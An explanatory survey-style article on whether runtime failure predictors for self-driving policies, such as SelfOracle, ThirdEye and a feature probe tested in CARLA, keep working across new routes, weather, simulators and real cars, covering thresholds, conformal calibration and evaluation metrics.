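# Do driving failure predictors keep working on new routes, in new weather and outside the simulator?

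## What does it mean for a driving failure predictor to transfer?

A driving failure predictor is a program that runs beside a self-driving system and warns when that system is about to fail, for instance by leaving the road or hitting another car. The warning gives a human driver or a backup routine a few seconds to take over. Engineers usually tune the predictor on one test track, in one kind of weather or in one simulator, but a car in ordinary use soon meets other conditions. A predictor transfers if it still works in conditions it wasn't tuned for. Researchers use several measures of whether a predictor works, and these measures are not equivalent.

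### The policy, its failures and the alarm

A failure predictor monitors a *driving policy*, the learned system that turns sensor input into a planned path or into steering and speed commands. Much of the research uses DAVE-2, a small neural network from NVIDIA that takes one image from a forward-facing camera and returns one number, a steering angle. In the simulator setup of *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022), that angle ranges from 25 degrees left to 25 degrees right. DAVE-2 learns by imitation, from images paired with the angles a human driver chose. It is an *end-to-end* system, in which learned networks handle every step from camera image to driving output. A *modular* system splits the work into separate parts, which *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) lists as perception, prediction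 of where other road users will go, planning and control. Some newer end-to-end policies have an inner structure that resembles those parts. For example, the three policies monitored in *SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) hold distinct internal representations of the surrounding traffic, the car itself and the road map.

Failure is judged by the behaviour of the whole car, because nobody can say with confidence which steering angle would be wrong at a single instant. The right angle depends on the speed, and the next command may correct a small error. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, therefore count collisions and episodes in which the car leaves the road, rather than errors in individual angles. Liang and colleagues count collisions, red-light violations, ignored stop signs and departures from the route.

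Crashes are easy to collect in a simulator but rare on real roads, so researchers who work with real drives use substitutes. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) compares a policy's output with the human driver's actions in recorded drives on Swiss roads, and marks a moment as hazardous when the steering angle or speed differs by more than a set amount. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) uses *disengagements*, moments when the automated system gives up control or a person takes over. It separates these system-level failures from component-level ones, such as a perception network mislabelling part of an image. Both substitutes indicate danger less reliably than crashes do, because a policy can differ from a human driver without any danger, and a disengagement may reflect the driver's caution as much as the car's behaviour.

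The predictor, or *monitor*, computes a risk score from some signal while the policy drives and raises an alarm when the score passes a fixed *threshold*. Most designs smooth the score first so that one odd frame does not set off the alarm. Stocco and Calzana average it over the last few frames, while Stocco and colleagues split the drive into short windows and take the mean or the highest score in each. The alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. In the Udacity simulator, a free driving simulator in which researchers developed several of these monitors, Grewal and colleagues consider three seconds sufficient at a cruising speed of 30 miles per hour, during which a car covers about 40 metres.

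### Four signals

*Reconstruction error* measures how unusual the camera image is. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes an image down to a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. Engineers train it on normal driving only, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and strange ones badly. For an image x and its rebuilt copy x′, the score is the mean squared difference over width W, height H and colour channels C:

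d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) · Σ (x − x′)²

SelfOracle, the monitor of Stocco and Calzana, uses this score. It needs no access to the policy's internals, which makes it easy to attach to any car. But the autoencoder and the policy share only their training images, so a badly trained policy can steer off an ordinary sunny road while the reconstruction error stays low.

*Predictive uncertainty* measures how much a network's outputs for one input vary. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times on the same input with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and uses the spread of the resulting steering angles as the score. A deep ensemble uses the spread across several networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points. If five such networks output 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 degrees, the score is low; if they output −10, 0, 3, 8 and 15, it is high. Dropout requires changes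 inside the policy network, whereas an ensemble keeps the network's design but needs several times the training and memory. Both methods measure disagreement, so the score can be low when networks trained on the same data all make the same mistake.

*Attention maps* show which pixels most influence the policy's output. ThirdEye, a monitor by Stocco and colleagues, computes how much a small change in each pixel would change the steering angle, then averages the result over several noisy copies of the image to make it more stable. In normal driving, the high values cluster on the lane edges. Before a failure, some of them are expected to shift to the background. ThirdEye can score a map in three ways: by its average brightness, by its change from the previous frame, or by the error of an autoencoder trained to reconstruct maps from normal driving.

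*Classifiers trained on recorded failures* differ from SelfOracle, ThirdEye and the uncertainty monitors of Grewal and colleagues, which need only normal driving. Hecker and colleagues split their recordings into three equal parts, one to train the policy, one to train the predictor on the policy's errors, and one for testing. The predictor needs separate data because a policy makes unrealistically few errors on its own training data. The inputs to these classifiers vary. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022) combines camera images with the car's state, such as sudden braking or swerving, and *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* uses the planned paths that preceded more than 2,600 disengagements of BMW development vehicles. Liang and colleagues use the policy's internal representations. In *Predicting Model Failure using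 Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), a second network learns to predict the steering error from attention maps, so the four signals can overlap. A weakness of this approach, according to the robotics paper *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), is that serious failures are too scarce to train a classifier on raw sensor data without overfitting, and the sources of failure differ between environments.

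### Setting a threshold and keeping score

The conditions in which engineers tune a predictor are its *source setting*; the different conditions in which it then has to work are its *target setting*. The threshold comes from the source. Stocco and Calzana collect the reconstruction errors from normal driving and fit a Gamma distribution to them, a lopsided bell curve that takes only positive values. They then choose a tolerable *false positive rate* ε, the share of safe moments at which the alarm sounds, and place the threshold θ so that exactly that share of the curve lies above it:

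θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

Here F(x) is the probability of an error no larger than x. In their worked example, the curve has shape 15 and rate 392, which puts the average error near 0.038. Setting ε to 1 percent gives a θ of about 0.065. Stocco and colleagues accept a false alarm rate of 5 percent, which would mean three minutes of alarm in an hour of safe driving. For a classifier, engineers can hold back some source routes and use them to pick the threshold, as Liang and colleagues do. In each case, the chosen rate can be expected to hold only for driving that resembles the source data.

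An invented example shows how researchers score the result. A monitor gives one score per second, and the car leaves the road twice. The last two seconds before each failure count as dangerous. The scores are 0.5 then 0.7 before the first failure, and 0.3 then 0.4 before the second. Five safe moments score 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.6.

*ROC-AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous moment scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Four dangerous and five safe moments make 20 pairs, and the dangerous moment scores higher in 16 of them, so the ROC-AUC is 0.80. This calculation doesn't use an alarm threshold. At a threshold of 0.45, one of the five safe moments sets off the alarm, so the false positive rate is 20 percent. *Event recall* is the share of failures preceded by an alarm within the allowed time window, which here is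 one in two. *Lead time* is the interval between the first valid alarm and the failure. It is two seconds for the first failure, while the second was missed and has no lead time. Liang and colleagues count a missed failure as zero and average over all failures, which gives one second.

Studies differ in when an alarm must sound to count as a correct prediction, and this alone can make their recall figures incomparable. In their main tests, Liang and colleagues count an alarm if it sounds within the two seconds before the failure. Stocco and Calzana count it only if it sounds in a window of about three seconds that ends more than four seconds before the failure, to leave time for a response. They would therefore treat an alarm one second before a crash as a miss, while Liang and colleagues would count it as a success.

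### Four changes of setting

Any difference between source data and target data is a *distribution shift*. Four kinds matter here, and they disturb different things.

The mildest change, in principle, is a new route or city. The cameras and the car stay the same, but the road layout and traffic differ. Liang and colleagues, for example, train their monitor on one set of simulated routes and run it on others. Routes often differ in weather too, so the road layout and traffic are seldom the only things that change.

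Weather and light change the image but may leave the road unchanged. To test the effect of such changes, Stocco and Calzana added rain, fog and snow of adjustable density and a day-night cycle to the Udacity simulator. They trained driving policies in the simulator's default conditions, then tested them on the same tracks in all of the new ones.

A second simulator reproduces the same road with different graphics and car physics. Some researchers use two general-purpose simulators together, as "digital siblings", instead of a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of one particular car and track.

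The largest step is from a simulator to a physical car, which is sometimes full-size but often a small model. The difference in behaviour between the two is called the *reality gap*, and *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) attributes it to sensors, physics and scenarios. Intermediate tests can separate these causes. For example, a real car can drive on simulated camera images, or on a mixture of real and simulated ones, so that its motion is real while researchers still control part of the policy's input.

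### Three questions about transfer

After any of these moves, one can ask whether the score still ranks dangerous moments above safe ones. One can also ask whether the old threshold still gives the intended alarm rate, or whether the same failures occur at all. A yes to one of these implies nothing about the others. Suppose the target setting doubles every score in the invented example, or halves it, and the threshold stays at 0.45:

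| Setting | ROC-AUC | False positive rate | Event recall | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.80 | 20% | 1 of 2 | 1 s |
| Target, all scores doubled | 0.80 | 60% | 2 of 2 | 2 s |
| Target, all scores halved | 0.80 | 0% | 0 of 2 | 0 s |

The ranking is unchanged in both targets, but the monitor is useless in both. Doubling the scores even improves recall, because the alarm then sounds most of the time. We can therefore conclude very little from recall without a false positive rate from the same setting.

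To test the ranking, researchers need safe and dangerous moments from the same target condition. If all the safe moments come from sunny laps and all the dangerous ones from foggy laps, a fog detector would get a perfect ROC-AUC. A driver in fog needs a predictor with *within-condition discrimination*, the ability to tell safe foggy moments from dangerous ones. This ability is also the most likely to fail to transfer, because the predictor receives the same unfamiliar images that disrupt the steering.

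Testing whether the alarm rate transfers requires *fixed-threshold transfer*, which means using the source threshold unchanged in the target setting, as a deployed car would. Many evaluations instead choose a new threshold using target data. Liang and colleagues report both results separately. A new threshold shows how well the score could perform after recalibration, but recalibrating requires labelled driving data from the new setting, which a car arriving there for the first time does not have.

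Finding out whether the failures themselves carry over requires a *closed-loop test* of the policy, but no predictor. In such a test, the policy's commands move the car and so determine what the camera records next. This matters because a slightly different steering response puts the car in a slightly different place, which after a few seconds may turn a crash into a near miss. If the crashes in a simulator have no counterpart on the road, even a monitor that predicts them perfectly is of no use there.

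The usual study designs cover these questions unevenly. New-route studies can test the ranking and, if it is held fixed, the threshold. They cannot match failures one to one, because a crash at one junction has no counterpart on a different road. Weather studies, almost by design, test a threshold set in fair weather. Whether they also test the ranking depends on where they count false alarms. Stocco and colleagues, like Grewal and colleagues, count them on sunny laps, so their results don't show how often the alarm would sound while the car drives safely through fog. Stocco and Calzana also label safe stretches within the bad-weather laps, so they can count false alarms there.

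Studies that compare two simulators, or a simulator and a physical car, mostly check whether the same policy fails in the same places when it drives the same road in both. If researchers also log a monitor's signal in both, they can check whether its scores stay on the same scale, which any fixed threshold depends on. Recorded road data allows fewer checks. A human was driving in the recordings of Hecker and colleagues, so the policy's errors never affected how the car moved, and researchers can test only how well those errors are predicted. The BMW vehicles drove themselves, but each disengagement ended the episode, so no one knows how many would have become accidents.

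## Why might a predictor fail under the same change that makes the car fail?

Suppose a driving policy learned only from dry roads in daylight, and the car enters fog. The camera images no longer resemble the training data, and the steering gets worse. The failure predictor receives the same images. It often learned from the same recordings too, and in some designs it uses numbers that the policy computes. The fog can therefore degrade both programs at once, and the warning then fails when the driver most needs it. But the predictor could plausibly keep working, because many predictors respond to unfamiliar images, so their scores should rise in fog as the steering gets worse. Experiments can test these two arguments because they imply different measurements.

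### What the predictor shares with the policy

Predictors differ in how much they share with the driving policy. SelfOracle's autoencoder shares only a camera and training images with it, whereas attention maps, dropout scores and the probe of Liang and colleagues all depend on the policy network. If fog completely hides a stopped car, no monitor that shares the camera can recover it from the image. A monitor that reads the policy's later layers can also miss a car that is faintly visible, because the policy's early layers may not register it.

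Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, demonstrated this limit with image classifiers. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two animals largely overlapped. A standard novelty score, the distance between a new image's features and those of the training images, separated dogs from familiar images barely better than chance (ROC-AUC 0.537). To find out how well any score could do, the researchers also fitted a classifier to the features of both familiar and novel images, using networks trained on a much larger image collection. A deployed monitor could not do this, because it would need the novel images in advance. The classifier still made errors on hard image sets, and any monitor using the same features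 would have at least as high an error rate. That minimum stayed above 5 percent for a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data.

Ensembles don't remove the problem. Disagreement between their members measures uncertainty about which of the known answers is right, and more training data reduces it on unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones. In a small experiment with a related method, Li and colleagues found that this kind of uncertainty became worse at flagging novel images as they added ordinary training data.

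They also point to a conflict between making a policy robust and monitoring it through its outputs. Engineers choose network designs and training data to make a policy ignore changes that don't matter, such as a slightly darker image. The better they succeed, the less such a change affects the policy's outputs, and the less a monitor can learn from them. This is harmless if the policy can cope with the change, but dangerous if the policy is insensitive to something that does matter.

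These experiments tested how well classifiers detect unfamiliar images, so their error rates don't carry over to steering networks. The reasoning about shared features still applies, and it implies that a monitor trained independently of the driving policy should hold up better. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) offers some support. Its monitor gives a list of known failure types to a general vision-language model, which takes both images and text, and asks it to judge recent driving footage. On 200 videos from a separate crash dataset, this monitor generalised better than classifiers trained on specific datasets. But the monitor and the classifiers differ in model type as well as training data, so independence from the policy may not be the reason.

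### Does a larger change give a stronger signal?

Evidence also supports the reply to the shared-cause argument. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large benchmark to test whether uncertainty methods stay *calibrated* on shifted data, meaning that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. According to the summary in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), adjusting a network's confidence after training was not enough under shift, while ensembles stayed calibrated. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), deep ensembles were still the best calibrated on heavily corrupted images, and Monte Carlo dropout did better than a single network.

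*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) studied networks that label every pixel in an image, and tested how well their uncertainty ranks wrong pixels above correct ones. This is separate from whether their confidence is calibrated. Strong noise and blur weakened the ranking, but much less than they damaged the labelling itself. The overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.764 to 0.186, while the ROC-AUC for picking out wrong pixels by their uncertainty fell from 0.765 to 0.655. The paper presents the fall in ROC-AUC as a 14 percent decline, but guessing scores 0.5, so the signal lost about two fifths of its advantage over guessing. All of that loss had already appeared under mild noise and blur, where the ROC-AUC was 0.648.

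Networks also differ in how much their uncertainty rises under the same shift. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) compares object detectors on photographs and on six kinds of unusual picture. On images of tattoos, Faster R-CNN lost about 76 percent of its accuracy while its uncertainty nearly doubled, from 0.796 to 1.569. Other detectors also became less certain as their accuracy fell, but some remained overconfident. An alarm based on uncertainty could therefore work with one network but fail to go off with another under the same shift.

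*Forecasting the Past* (2026) trained driving policies for roundabouts, merges and intersections in a simple highway simulator. Its monitor learned from collision-free episodes and scored how far new traffic movements departed from them. It separated 1,000 safe episodes from 1,000 collisions most easily in the merge scenario, because the crashes there involved clearly different driving patterns. A novelty score works well when danger looks unusual, but the experiment included no safe drives in fog, which such a score could wrongly flag as dangerous.

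Learning theory also suggests that large changes are easier to detect. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that an algorithm that sees only familiar data can't come arbitrarily close to the best possible novelty detector as that data grows if familiar and novel inputs may overlap, and that it can still fail when they don't. It can succeed when, for example, novel images differ clearly in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened part of this negative result by showing that a lack of overlap isn't enough on its own, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many possible boundaries. It is enough if familiar and novel inputs are always at least a fixed distance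 apart, or if they don't overlap and either one has a sufficiently smooth distribution. Thick fog plausibly meets the distance condition, but a road marking that differs slightly from the ones in the training data may not.

### Novelty and failure come apart

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some failures and raise some false alarms. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between inputs that differ from the training data and inputs that the network gets wrong. The two groups overlap, but the network handles some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fails on some familiar ones.

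A detector that flags unfamiliar images raises false alarms when the change is harmless. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs, their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4 percent at the first step, then to 55.2 and 37.9 percent. A detector that rejected every image at the first step would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. Some shifts do not reduce accuracy at all. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, is 74.3 percent accurate on the artistic renderings of ImageNet-R, compared with 66.7 percent on the original ImageNet photographs. A car might meet a similar shift on a street lined with festival decorations, where the camera image is strange but the lane is clear.

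A network can make errors on familiar data, and a monitor that looks only for novelty will miss them. One classifier that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. To measure how many errors such a monitor would miss, they simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every image from a novel dataset and accepts every image from the familiar one. They tested it with 27 novel datasets and two network designs. When the novel images showed unknown kinds of objects, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most of the tests. It missed more when the novel images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated versions of familiar ones. The researchers also compared six real monitors and got different results when they scored them on detecting novelty than when they scored them on detecting errors, so a developer who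 picks a monitor by its novelty score may pick the wrong one.

Some designs try to avoid the false alarms by requiring two kinds of evidence. FIPER, a monitor for robot policies described in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), raises an alarm only if both the observations are unusual and the policy's proposed actions are highly uncertain. It still predicted 91 percent of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a version that needed only one of the two signs. However, requiring both signs delays the alarm and misses any failure that begins in a familiar scene.

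### Two ways fog can change the scores

An invented example shows why the difference between the two arguments matters in practice. In clear weather, a monitor's scores at safe moments follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and its scores at dangerous moments follow N(2, 1). An alarm threshold of 1.645 flags 5 percent of safe moments and 64 percent of dangerous moments. The second figure is the *recall*. The ROC-AUC is Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92, where 2 is the gap between the two means and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from N(0, 1) falls below x.

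Fog might make every image look stranger and raise all the scores by 1. Or it might hide the signs of danger, so that dangerous moments score 1 lower and safe ones score the same as before.

| Conditions | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |
| Fog raises all scores | 1.645 | 26% | 91% | 0.92 |
| Fog raises all scores, new threshold | 2.645 | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |
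| Fog lowers dangerous scores | 1.645 | 5% | 26% | 0.76 |
| Fog lowers dangerous scores, new threshold | 0.645 | 26% | 64% | 0.76 |

If all scores rise, the monitor gives too many false alarms, but raising the threshold by 1 fully restores its performance. No threshold can do this when only the scores for dangerous cases fall. Lowering the threshold brings recall back to 64 percent but raises the false alarm rate to 26 percent. This second problem is also harder to notice, because an engineer who tests the monitor on safe foggy drives would find the intended 5 percent false alarm rate and see no reason to change anything.

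If the reply about novelty is right, we should see something like the first pattern, with higher scores everywhere and an outdated threshold. If the shared-cause argument is right, the gap between safe and dangerous scores should shrink. That can also happen with a novelty detector. If fog raises the safe scores by 1 but the dangerous scores are already at their maximum, the gap again falls from 2 to 1 and the ROC-AUC falls to 0.76.

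### What conformal calibration can guarantee

Many recent monitors set their threshold by *conformal calibration*, a procedure with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose an engineer will accept an alarm on 5 percent of safe drives. The engineer records 99 safe drives that were not used to train the monitor, notes the monitor's highest score in each, and sorts these peaks from low to high. The 95th peak becomes the threshold. In general, for n drives and a tolerated rate α, the threshold is the peak at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

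The guarantee assumes that the next safe drive resembles the other 99. Its peak is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and it exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 5 percent, whatever the distribution of scores. SelfOracle's threshold, by contrast, depends on how well a Gamma curve fits the data.

The argument does need *exchangeability*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that, informally, a sequence is exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. Ninety-nine sunny drives followed by a foggy one aren't exchangeable if fog raises the scores, because the highest peak would nearly always come last. Neighbouring video frames aren't exchangeable either, because each closely resembles the one before, so the example uses one peak per drive.

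When exchangeability fails, the guarantee weakens by an amount that mathematicians can bound. Let P be the distribution of safe scores in the source setting and Q the distribution in the target setting. Their *total variation distance*, d(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. *Coverage* here means the share of safe drives that stay at or below the threshold. Under P it is at least 1 − α, and staying below the threshold is an event like any other, so its probability can change by at most the distance:

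coverage in the target setting ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q)

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) states the bound in this simple form. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general version that also holds when the calibration data drifts during collection. For independent data, their bound uses twice the average distance between the calibration points and the new point.

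If we treat each score in the invented fog example as one independent drive, the distance between N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) is 0.38, so the bound allows false alarms to rise from 5 to 43 percent. They actually rose to 26 percent. The distance between the camera images would be far larger, close to 1, because almost anyone can tell a foggy picture from a clear one. The bound would then allow any false alarm rate. Barber and colleagues stress the general point that the distance between scores can be small even when the distance between the raw inputs is large.

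When a car enters a new setting, the bound does more to explain a predictor's failure than to guard against it. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the distance between the two distributions is impractical to estimate without knowing both. Barber and colleagues add that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will be too low or too high. No method can guarantee anything if the new data bears no resemblance to the old.

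Their experiments, which use a procedure closely related to the one above, show drops in coverage large enough to matter in practice. With a target of 90 percent, average coverage fell to about 84 percent in simulated data, both when the underlying relationship changed abruptly and when it drifted slowly. Coverage was lower still, at 74 percent, in a geographical test. The researchers calibrated predictions of the change in Democratic votes at the 2020 US presidential election on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone, then applied them to 1,957 counties elsewhere. The test did not involve driving, but tuning a monitor in one city and using it in another is the same kind of mistake.

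A threshold calibrated on safe drives also provides no guarantee about recall. If fog shifts the dangerous scores from N(2, 1) to N(1, 1) and leaves the safe ones unchanged, d(P, Q) is 0 and the guarantee on false alarms still holds, but recall falls from 64 to 26 percent. An engineer with enough recorded failures could calibrate on those instead and bound the share of misses. The same kind of shift would break that guarantee too, and in this example the drop of 38 percentage points is almost as large as the distance between the two distributions of dangerous scores.

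### The test within one condition

Measuring the monitor's ROC-AUC within a single condition, such as fog, shows which of the two arguments holds. If it stays near its clear-weather level, the shift has only moved the scores, and a new threshold will fix the problem. If it drops towards 0.5, the monitor has failed along with the policy.

Pooling results across weather conditions can hide such a failure. For example, a monitor that detects only fog might produce scores that follow N(0, 1) in clear weather and N(2, 1) in fog, whether or not the car is in danger. Its ROC-AUC is 0.5 within either condition, but comparing safe clear moments with dangerous foggy ones raises it to 0.92, the same as the useful monitor in the table. In a more realistic mixture, where half of all driving is foggy, and 20 percent of foggy moments but only 2 percent of clear ones are dangerous, the ROC-AUC over all the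 data is still 0.69.

A predictor can also use elapsed time as a shortcut. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) study robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In their simulations, every failed attempt runs until the time limit, so a clock that uses only elapsed time could flag all the failures in one set of tasks with about 10 percent false alarms. They therefore compare only attempts at the same task under the same condition, and only up to the length of the shortest recorded attempt. With these restrictions, the clock scores 0.500.

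Under this stricter test, a monitor trained in advance and never updated scored 0.62 on the task it had learned. After a switch to another task it scored 0.536, averaged over four policies on real robot arms. This drop is what the shared-cause argument would lead us to expect, but the change was more severe than a change of weather. Each task had its own version of the policy, so after the switch the monitor received features from a network it had not been trained on. In simulation, where Jadhav and colleagues changed the lighting, the objects or the camera position, monitors of the same type scored between 0.66 and 0.78. A novelty score that used no failure labels did better than these monitors on three of the five simulated test sets and worse on two, and the results as a whole do not clearly favor either argument.

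The signals can also behave differently under the same shift. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of a robot policy's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate from 57 to 17 percent. Within failed attempts, they tested whether a monitor could tell the last steps before the failure from earlier ones. The rectangle was present throughout, so detecting it did not help. A simple classifier on the policy's internal features reached a ROC-AUC of 0.972, but this is probably too high because the classifier had been fitted on attempts with the same tasks and starting positions. When the researchers shifted the image sideways instead, without refitting the classifier, it scored 0.689. It had learned something about failure beyond the rectangle, but much of its advantage was lost under the new shift.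 Changing the colours caused no failures in 100 attempts, so there were no resulting failures to predict.

Mahato and Ren also measured how much the policy's actions varied when they slightly disturbed its input image, a measure closer to predictive uncertainty. The rectangle made the policy fail in 83 of 100 attempts, but with it in place this measure scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

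## Do predictors keep working on new routes and in new cities?

A new route is the mildest of the four changes of setting. Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this change directly with three end-to-end policies in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their monitor still ranked dangerous moments above safe ones on routes not used to tune it, and its old alarm thresholds still worked fairly well. The evidence from real cities is weaker because it comes mostly from networks that forecast where other vehicles will go, and those can make large errors without causing an accident.

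### A probe of the policy's own features

The monitor, called the Structured Representation Probe (SRP), uses numbers that the driving policy already computes. The three policies, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, each describe a scene with lists of feature vectors. *Actor* vectors describe other road users, *ego* vectors describe the car's own motion and plans, and *map* vectors describe the lanes and other parts of the road. The policy stays frozen while the probe is trained, so the training doesn't change how the car drives.

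For each feature vector x, SRP computes a danger value:

ℓ = w · x + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training, and each vector type (actor, ego and map) has its own w and b. Before this step, SRP rescales every feature by its mean and standard deviation on the training routes, and it uses the same statistics on any new route.

The next step combines the values of all N vectors into one. A plain average would hide a single dangerous car among many harmless objects, while a sum would grow with the amount of traffic. SRP uses *log-mean-exp pooling* instead:

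g = log( (1/N) · Σ exp(ℓ) )

The result always lies between the average and the largest value. Suppose nine objects have a danger value of −2 and one has a value of 3. Their average is −1.5, but g is 0.76. A logistic function then turns g into a risk score between 0 and 1. The score here is 0.68, whereas using the average would give 0.18. Doubling the number of objects with each value doesn't change the score.

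Liang and colleagues collected failures by having each policy drive the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark that covers several towns and kinds of weather. They labelled a frame as dangerous if a failure occurred in that frame or within the next two seconds. They trained the probe on 132 routes, used another 44 to choose the best version of the probe and its alarm threshold, and tested it on the remaining 44.

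During training, the probe also learned to predict three kinds of failure separately: collisions with moving road users, collisions with static objects, and broken traffic rules or departures from the route. The alarm doesn't use these extra outputs, but learning them raised the ROC-AUC on DriveTransformer from 0.793 to 0.833. The probe has at most about 2,300 parameters, which limits how much it can memorise about individual routes. Computing its score adds less than 3 percent to the policy's running time.

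### Ranking and alarms on unfamiliar routes

The researchers tested transfer on 220 new Bench2Drive routes and the 20 validation routes of CARLA Leaderboard 2.0, a public driving benchmark, without changing the policies or the probes. The table shows their results with the original thresholds, using a lead time of zero for each missed failure.

| Routes | Policy | ROC-AUC | False positive rate | Event recall | Mean lead time |
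|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test routes | DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 5.20% | 0.437 | 0.62 s |
| Original test routes | UniAD | 0.868 | 5.65% | 0.765 | 1.16 s |
| Original test routes | VAD | 0.853 | 5.77% | 0.812 | 1.40 s |
| New Bench2Drive routes | DriveTransformer | 0.807 | 6.36% | 0.723 | 1.16 s |
| New Bench2Drive routes | UniAD | 0.864 | 5.53% | 0.719 | 1.18 s |
| New Bench2Drive routes | VAD | 0.923 | 2.66% | 0.690 | 1.07 s |
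| Leaderboard 2.0 | DriveTransformer | 0.769 | 2.88% | 0.684 | 1.08 s |
| Leaderboard 2.0 | UniAD | 0.829 | 5.56% | 0.500 | 0.73 s |
| Leaderboard 2.0 | VAD | 0.878 | 2.78% | 0.647 | 1.16 s |

The monitors still ranked failures above safe driving in all six transfers. The largest drop in ROC-AUC was 0.064, for DriveTransformer on the Leaderboard routes, and VAD's ROC-AUC rose on both sets. VAD's monitor hadn't changed, so the failures on those routes must have been easier to tell from safe driving. The route sets evidently differ in difficulty as well as familiarity, so the small drops don't measure the effect of unfamiliar roads alone.

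The false positive rate changed more, from between 5.2 and 5.8 percent on the original test routes to between 2.66 and 6.36 percent on the new ones. For VAD on the new Bench2Drive routes, it halved, and recall fell from 0.812 to 0.690 even though the ranking had improved. When the researchers chose a new threshold for these routes, allowing up to 5 percent false positives, recall rose to 0.793. This resembles the harmless pattern from the previous section, in which scores shift together and recalibration fixes the problem.

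The results for UniAD on the Leaderboard routes look more like the harmful pattern. The false positive rate didn't change, but the predictor caught only half of the failures, compared with about three quarters on the original test routes. Choosing a new threshold to keep the false positive rate below 5 percent didn't help, as the predictor then caught 44.4 percent of failures.

Even the successful alarms leave little time. The mean lead time counts missed failures as zero, so we divide it by the recall to get the mean for detected failures, which is between 1.5 and 1.8 seconds for the six transfers. The test counts only alarms in the last two seconds before a failure, so earlier warnings would not have raised this figure much. Grewal and colleagues considered three seconds sufficient for a driver at 30 miles per hour. An alarm that comes half as early might trigger automatic braking, but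 it would be less useful to a person.

### How much the CARLA result can support

The Leaderboard recalls are based on very few failures. Liang and colleagues count only the first failure on each route, so the 20 routes can give at most 20 failures per policy. They don't report each policy's total, but we can infer it from the published fractions. For DriveTransformer, 0.737 and 0.684 match 14 and 13 out of 19. UniAD's 0.444 and 0.500 match 8 and 9 out of 18, and VAD's 0.765 and 0.647 match 13 and 11 out of 17. With 8 of 18 caught, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true recall runs from about 0.25 to 0.66, so the apparent weakness of UniAD's monitor could be partly bad luck. If these counts are right, each policy failed on at least 17 of the 20 routes, so this test includes few drives without a failure.

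A much simpler monitor may also do as well. Liang and colleagues compared SRP with a *temporal consistency* score, which is higher the more the policy's plans and controls have changed over recent frames. On the original test routes, with thresholds fixed in advance, this score caught 60.1 percent of DriveTransformer's failures, while SRP caught 43.7 percent. It also had a lower false alarm rate, at 4.30 percent against 5.20 percent.

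But SRP was better at ranking individual frames, with a ROC-AUC of 0.833 against 0.715, and it flagged 25.6 percent of the dangerous frames against 12.6 percent. The frame and event results probably differ because event recall requires only one alarm before each failure, so a score that jumps briefly before many failures can beat one that stays high before fewer. SRP caught more failures on the other two policies. The test split has only 44 routes, so the gap on DriveTransformer may reflect a few events.

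SRP and temporal consistency can be compared only on the original routes, because the published transfer results cover SRP alone. We don't know whether temporal consistency would have transferred better. It might have, since it depends on changes in the plan and isn't trained to recognize what danger looks like on the training routes.

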